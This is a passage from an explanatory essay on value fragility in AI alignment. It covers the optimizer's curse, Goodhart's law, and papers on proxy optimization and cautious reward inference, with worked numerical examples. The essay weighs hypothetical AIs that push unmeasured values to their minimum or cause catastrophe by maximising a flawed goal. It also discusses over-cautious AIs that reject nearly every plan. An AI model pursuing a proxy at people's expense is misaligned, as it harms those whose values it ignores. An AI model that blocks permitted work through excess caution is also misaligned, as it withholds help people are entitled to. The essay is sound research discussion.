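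Dearnaley is more optimistic. His *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that value learners which start close enough to human values will converge on them, because a capable AI with good intentions can work out, or be persuaded by people, that its values need correcting. On this view, designers don't have to get everything right on the first try.

An AI could avoid the problem if it treats its goal definition as a fallible attempt to describe what people want. It would then count people's protests as evidence against the definition. But if the definition is final, as in the heroin example, learning more makes the AI more confident in the wrong goal. Yudkowsky expects trouble even when the definition is fallible, because the designers must still tell the AI what counts as evidence about V, and a strong search would magnify any mistake in that instruction too.

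Dearnaley's comparison with science is weaker here for the same reason. A physicist with a wrong theory eventually gets measurements that contradict it, but an AI with a wrong target can check its predictions about brains against real brains and find them all correct.

### Does caution leave the AI useful?

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Its behavior also depends on what it compares each route with. If it compares routes with staying where it is, it will tend to stay put whenever it is very unsure. The researchers got the best results by comparing routes with typical behavior in training. They think this worked because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

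The robot also needs a broad enough prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only simple linear reward functions and warn that the method will fail if none of them comes close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, allows the true reward to differ in kind from those a designer writes down, but it still needs a prior over true rewards. Designers who fear they have left something out will want to add more hypotheses to it.

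Adding hypotheses, though, makes a cautious AI reject more plans. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggested that no hypothesis has to be completely true, as long as every plan that people would reject is bad under at least one of them. Suppose an AI rejects any plan that is bad under at least one hypothesis, and each hypothesis independently rules out 3% of new plans. About 5% of new plans pass with 100 hypotheses, but only about one in 17 trillion passes with 1,000. Real hypotheses would rule out many of the same plans, so the effect would be less extreme, but a prior that covers every human value could still leave an AI with very few plans it would accept.

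Yudkowsky warns that if the AI's caution is a nuisance, its programmers may turn that caution off for cases that seem safe, and the AI's search will then find the flaws in their definition of "safe". Giving the AI an uncertainty that it can never resolve wouldn't help. If no evidence can change its beliefs about T, people shouting at it to stop won't change them either.

Investigation is the best answer to excessive caution, since a robot that can ask Alice about the gold doesn't have to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect such questions to be essential. But asking takes time and resources, and Demski points out that an AI won't spend unlimited amounts of either on answers. Eventually, it may be left with hypotheses that it can't tell apart using any evidence it can get. It then has to act on a mixture of them, so it again needs a way to combine them.

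Armstrong accepts that some uncertainty will always remain. Wei Dai objected that an AI permanently unsure of its goal would waste an astronomical amount of resources on things people might value but don't. Armstrong would rather accept that known loss than risk maximizing the wrong thing, especially if extra resources add less and less value. How much people lose depends heavily on how value grows with resources. Suppose an AI has 10^20 units of resources and uses only 1% of them on what people really value. If value is proportional to resources, people lose 99% of it. If value rises with the logarithm of resources, they lose only 10%.

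## How much support does the optimizer's curse give to value fragility?

How badly anyone needs these remedies depends on whether value fragility is true. People who worry about AI often cite the optimizer's curse in support of it, but the curse bears on only part of the argument. In steps, the argument is:

1. An AI's goal, U, differs somewhat from what humans value, V.
2. The AI optimizes U strongly, so the world ends up in a state that scores close to the highest possible U.
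3. States that score that high on U are worth very little by V.
4. Therefore, humans lose most of what they value.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. The optimizer's curse gives a reason to expect U to exceed V in the state the AI picks, because selection favors upward errors. That is weaker than premise 3, since U can exceed V by a lot even when V is high.

In the earlier example with 100 options and equally large normal errors, the chosen option was on average worth 1.77 and fell short of its estimate by the same amount. With a billion options, both figures rise to about 4.3, so the chooser is more disappointed but also gets a more valuable option.

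On Arbital, Yudkowsky combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and calls the result "Goodhart's Curse". He concedes that the exact conditions for it "have not yet been written out in a convincing way", and mentions correlated normal variables as a case where choosing the highest proxy works well.

He also hints at what the missing condition might be. For premise 3 to hold, something nearly worthless has to score higher on the proxy than anything good does. If an AI maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness, it can get the most smiles by making tiny molecular smiley faces, which contain almost no happiness. An AI that maximized true happiness would also produce more smiles than usual, but perhaps only one for every 10^30 that the first AI could make.

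### An average over errors and a claim about most errors

The curse is also a result about average disappointment, which Smith and Winkler calculate over an assumed distribution of errors. Value fragility is a claim about the effects of most small errors in a goal, and its defenders often don't say how likely each error is.

In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes an example from Yudkowsky, who expects that if someone begins to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value created by an AI using it will fall off rapidly. The specification has 8,000 bits, so there are 8,000 ways to flip a single bit.

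Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, and an AI with any of these altered specifications gives its own favorite future a score of 100. Here are three possibilities:

| What the 8,000 altered goals lead to | Average disappointment |
|---|---|
| All of them lead to futures worth 99 | 1 |
| 7,920 lead to futures worth 100, and 80 to futures worth 0 | 1 |
| 80 lead to futures worth 100, and 7,920 to futures worth 0 | 99 |

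The AI is disappointing on average in all three cases, but only the third is an example of value fragility. In the first case, designers could ignore small errors. In the second, they would want to search for the 80 disastrous goals. In the third, getting close to human values would hardly help. The averages in the table also assume that each altered goal is equally likely.

Carlsmith says extremal Goodhart is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. The argument is that if the correlation between U and V breaks down when U is very high, people should expect a state with very high U to have about as much V as a random state, and a random arrangement of matter is worth about nothing to them. He doesn't think this argument is airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

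### What happens to values that a goal leaves out

One explanation is that resources are limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that people care about. People always want more of each attribute, but increasing any one uses up limited resources. Each attribute also has a minimum. The AI's goal includes only some of the attributes.

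They prove that if the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute that the goal leaves out is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its goal counts. Its score would go up, so it wouldn't have finished optimizing.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no amount can fall below zero, that the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and that the AI running the site maximizes only the sum of the first two. As the AI shifts resources toward these, the total value might rise from 16 to 20, when all four are at 5. But the AI keeps shifting resources until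 the first two reach 7.07 and the others reach zero, which brings the total down to 14.1.

This result supports premise 3 much more directly than the curse does, because it requires no noise and applies to every goal that leaves something out. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since the attributes at their minimum might not matter much.

The proof also assumes that every attribute uses up resources. An AI that maximizes a factory's output won't cut the workers' sleep to the minimum if tired workers produce less. Their sleep is safe as long as the AI needs them, though a more capable AI might replace them with machines.

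### When does leaving something out do harm?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the harm has no limit. Ignoring the minimums, the states that the available resources allow and that are worth at least a given amount must form a closed and bounded set, for every such amount. When this holds, an AI whose goal leaves out an attribute will eventually push total value below any given level, provided that attribute's minimum is low enough.

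The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. His example has two attributes, such as happiness, x, and beauty, y. The true value is x + y, neither attribute can be negative, and the resource constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

In the best state, x and y are each about 3.32, and the state is worth 6.64. If an AI maximizes x alone, it lowers y to zero. Since 2^0 is 1, this leaves 19 for 2^x, so x is log₂ 19, or about 4.25, and the final state is worth 4.25.

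Whether people lose depends on where they start. They lose 1.75 if they start at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but gain 0.25 if they start at (2, 2), which is worth 4. The condition holds in both cases, so it is too weak to show that the AI makes things worse.

People are protected here because beauty can't fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, the AI would give up 10 units of beauty for another 0.07 of happiness, and the final state would be worth about −5.7.

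The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and the AI does the same kind of harm, but the condition no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best possible state, at least one attribute that the goal leaves out is above its minimum. If so, the AI's final state falls short of the best.
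- *Actual Balance*: some attribute that the goal leaves out is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. If so, the AI eventually makes things worse than they are now.

A start at (3, 3) satisfies both conditions, but a start at (2, 2) satisfies only the first. Neth's everyday example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department may do well to publish many more papers that are each slightly less significant, but if the significance of each paper falls to the minimum, no number of papers will make up for it.

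Actual Balance is plausible, but it comes close to assuming the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the AI will drive the attribute to its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that any such world is worse than today's. "Worse than today" is also a much weaker claim than "almost nothing of worth". In Neth's example, the AI's final state still has 64% of the best possible value.

How much people lose also depends on how their values combine. If they valued the product xy instead of the sum, the best state would be worth 11.0 and the AI's final state would be worth nothing. In Yudkowsky's example of a civilization without boredom, values combine in something like this way, since losing one ruins all the others.

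These results describe what happens in the long run when the AI's goal is fixed. Neth points out that they don't show how soon the harm arrives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the harm in their model by repeatedly changing which attributes the goal counts. Neth replies that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, which is the work they used a proxy to avoid.

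### Goals that count everything but weigh it wrongly

An AI's goal might include every attribute but give some of them the wrong weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such goals. In its example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings, the AI will give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

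They look at the states in which nobody could raise one attribute without lowering another. Each of these states is best under some goal that values every attribute, so the worst of them is the worst outcome such a goal can lead to. In Neth's example, that state is worth 4.25, so an AI that cares at all about both happiness and beauty can't do worse than 4.25.

The typical result can be much better than the worst. Suppose the AI maximizes wx + (1 − w)y in Neth's example, where the correct weight, w, is 0.5. The following table shows where it ends up, and what that is worth if people value the sum or the product:

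| Weight on x | Final x | Final y | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 11.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 10.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 4.2 |
| 0.95 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 0 |

A small error in the weight does little harm here. With a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, people lose about 1% of the sum or 3% of the product.

The claim that most wrong weights do harm has no definite meaning without a distribution of errors. If people value the sum and start at (3, 3), the AI makes them worse off when w is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely, that happens 40% of the time. If instead the ratio of the two weights can be anything from a million to one down to one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely, it happens about 90% of the time.

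Small errors in an AI's goal can be disastrous when the attributes trade off at a constant rate. Suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 10, and the AI maximizes 0.51x + 0.49y. It ends up with 10 units of x and none of y. This is still an optimal outcome for people who value the sum, but it is worth nothing to people who value the product. In the second case, however, the AI treats x and y as substitutes when people need both, so the goal's error is more than a slightly wrong weight.

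### Some bad goals or nearly all of them?

Cross and colleagues also ask whether designers could rule out disastrous goals by testing how often an AI's goal agrees with human values. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The AI's goal agrees with them about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, so the AI crashes the trains. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and an error about just one of them can still lead the AI to cause a crash.

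For worlds that vary continuously, they prove that some disastrous goal will pass any test that allows even a tiny rate of disagreement. Roughly speaking, this goal matches human values except for a narrow spike at the worst possible state. The spike can be so narrow that a test almost never finds it, but a strong enough optimizer will.

The construction by Cross and colleagues proves that a disastrous goal exists, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. They call the construction "not particularly natural" and expect that goals which pass a strict test will usually be fine.

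Calculating how likely a disaster is requires a prior over goals. One natural choice is a *simplicity prior*, which gives more probability to goals with shorter descriptions. But the length of a description depends on the language. The spiked goal gets a probability of about one in eight if the language describes it in 3 bits, and about one in a quadrillion if the language needs 50 bits. Cross and colleagues conclude that nobody can estimate the risk this way without knowing which language matches real training.

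A limit on the largest error would rule out the spike. But *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, argues that designers probably can't guarantee such a limit. Designers would have to check everywhere, because a change in one tiny region can make the largest error much bigger.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to a claim about most goals. They treat human preferences and the environment as random and study a very capable AI that maximizes a fixed goal defined over outcomes.

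One paper compares two robots that know nothing about human preferences. One acts at random, so it probably falls over, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a random goal, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, nearly every goal leads such an AI to catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

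A simplified calculation shows why the amount of information matters. Suppose that any goal chosen without knowing human preferences has at most a 2^−1000 chance of leading to a good outcome. A 100-bit message about those preferences lets designers pick from 2^100 goals, so their chance of success is at most 2^100 × 2^−1000, or 2^−900. They would need roughly 1,000 bits to have a good chance.

This comes much closer than the optimizer's curse to what premise 3 requires, but it assumes part of the premise. Marklund and colleagues consider situations in which almost all outcomes are worth about zero, and maximizing an unrelated goal leads to one of them.

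It might also be possible to obtain enough information. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 100,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiment supply at most 100,000 bits. The text that language models learn from contains far more, though only some of it concerns what people want. Whether this is enough depends on how rare good outcomes are.

Premise 2 matters here too, because Marklund and colleagues prove that if designers limit the AI's capabilities by the right amount, the same kind of goal leads to valuable outcomes instead of catastrophe.

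### Do imperfect motives collapse?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks the fragility argument proves too much. His brother cares about him, but presumably not perfectly. If strong optimization always ruined imperfect motives, a superintelligent brother with complete power would create a future that Turner found worthless, but Turner doesn't believe this would happen.

He is just as confident about his own motives. If he could make himself smarter, he would reject any change he expected would make him stop caring about his brother. So he sees no reason why his imperfect care should collapse as he reflects and becomes more capable.

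Carlsmith also notices that if small differences in values are fatal, then many humans are about as dangerous to one another as an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky considers a future ruined if people repeat a single ideal experience forever or live inside experience machines, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with futures like these.

Carlsmith thinks many humans would do much better than that, but he also describes how human values could diverge. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

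Turner's example is a good objection to the claim that *any* imperfection is fatal, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Nobody has seen a person gain that much power, so Turner has to rely on introspection, and he later described his presentation as somewhat confused. Evolution also favored people who cared about their relatives, whereas an AI's goal comes from training. And Turner wants his brother to have a life that is good by his brother's standards, so he would presumably listen if his brother objected, while an AI with a fixed list of things to maximize might not.

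In his other objection, to premise 2, Turner argues that an agent doesn't have to consider a trillion plans and carry out the one it rates highest. He knows that such a search would favor plans that only look good, so he wouldn't use it to decide how to help his brother. He would avoid looking for plans likely to fool him.

One reply is that competent planning still involves selection. Someone who thinks of three plans and picks the best-looking one also favors plans they have overestimated, though less strongly. Arbital makes a similar point about an AI that improves a plan step by step without listing the alternatives. The AI chooses each step using its estimate of what would be better, so errors in that estimate also guide its choices.

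Weak selection can be dangerous if an agent repeats it often enough. In the earlier example, one option in a million looked excellent but was terrible. An agent that considers 1,000 options has only a 0.1% chance of choosing a terrible one. If it makes 1,000 such decisions, it has a 63% chance of choosing a terrible one at least once.

That calculation assumes the agent draws its options at random. If Turner's plans come from a real wish to help his brother, terrible plans that look excellent may come to mind much less often than one time in a million. So the dispute is partly about how an AI comes up with its plans, which the optimizer's curse doesn't address because it takes the list of options as given.

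### Is serious harm the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further than most of these works. It concludes that if developers keep optimizing general-purpose AI, a "plausible default" is the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which improving the proxy makes the true goal worse. It begins by separating four sources of error:

- *Approximation error*: a model of limited size can't represent the ideal behavior exactly.
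- *Estimation error*: the training data are only a limited sample of the situations the model will face.
- *Optimization error*: training doesn't find the best possible settings for the model.
- *Misspecification*: the training objective differs from what the developers really want.

The first three would remain even if the objective were perfect, and the fourth would remain even if training were perfect. The paper treats each of the first three as a loss, but optimization error can help. Developers sometimes stop training early because the model then does better on new data.

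This list is good support for premise 1, since some gap between an AI's goal and human values is almost certain. The argument for premise 3 is weaker. According to the paper, avoiding the strong form requires the error to have a thinner tail than the true value, which is unlikely because human preferences are complicated and the error can grow in many directions.

But that requirement is too strict. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normal, and the error's standard deviation is ten times as large. The error then has a much fatter tail than the true value, but each extra point of score still adds about 0.01 to the expected true value, so stronger selection helps. Independent errors with a heavy enough tail can undo the gains from selection, but they can't make selection worse than choosing at random.

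*Take Goodhart Seriously* acknowledges that the results it relies on cover only particular families of distributions. It also argues that nobody can know the real tails, because nobody can write down the true goal. If so, nobody can know that the strong form is the default either.

The reward-model experiments by Kwa and colleagues and by Gui and colleagues were mostly reassuring, but they are inconclusive because they involved much weaker optimization than the paper is about.

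Not knowing the tails is still a reason for caution. The paper recommends limiting optimization, which developers could do by stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent. If a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as such a limit, the limit is worthwhile whenever it prevents a disaster with more than a 1% chance of happening. But the limit would be hard to set, because by the paper's own argument developers can't find the breaking point in advance, so they wouldn't know how early to stop.
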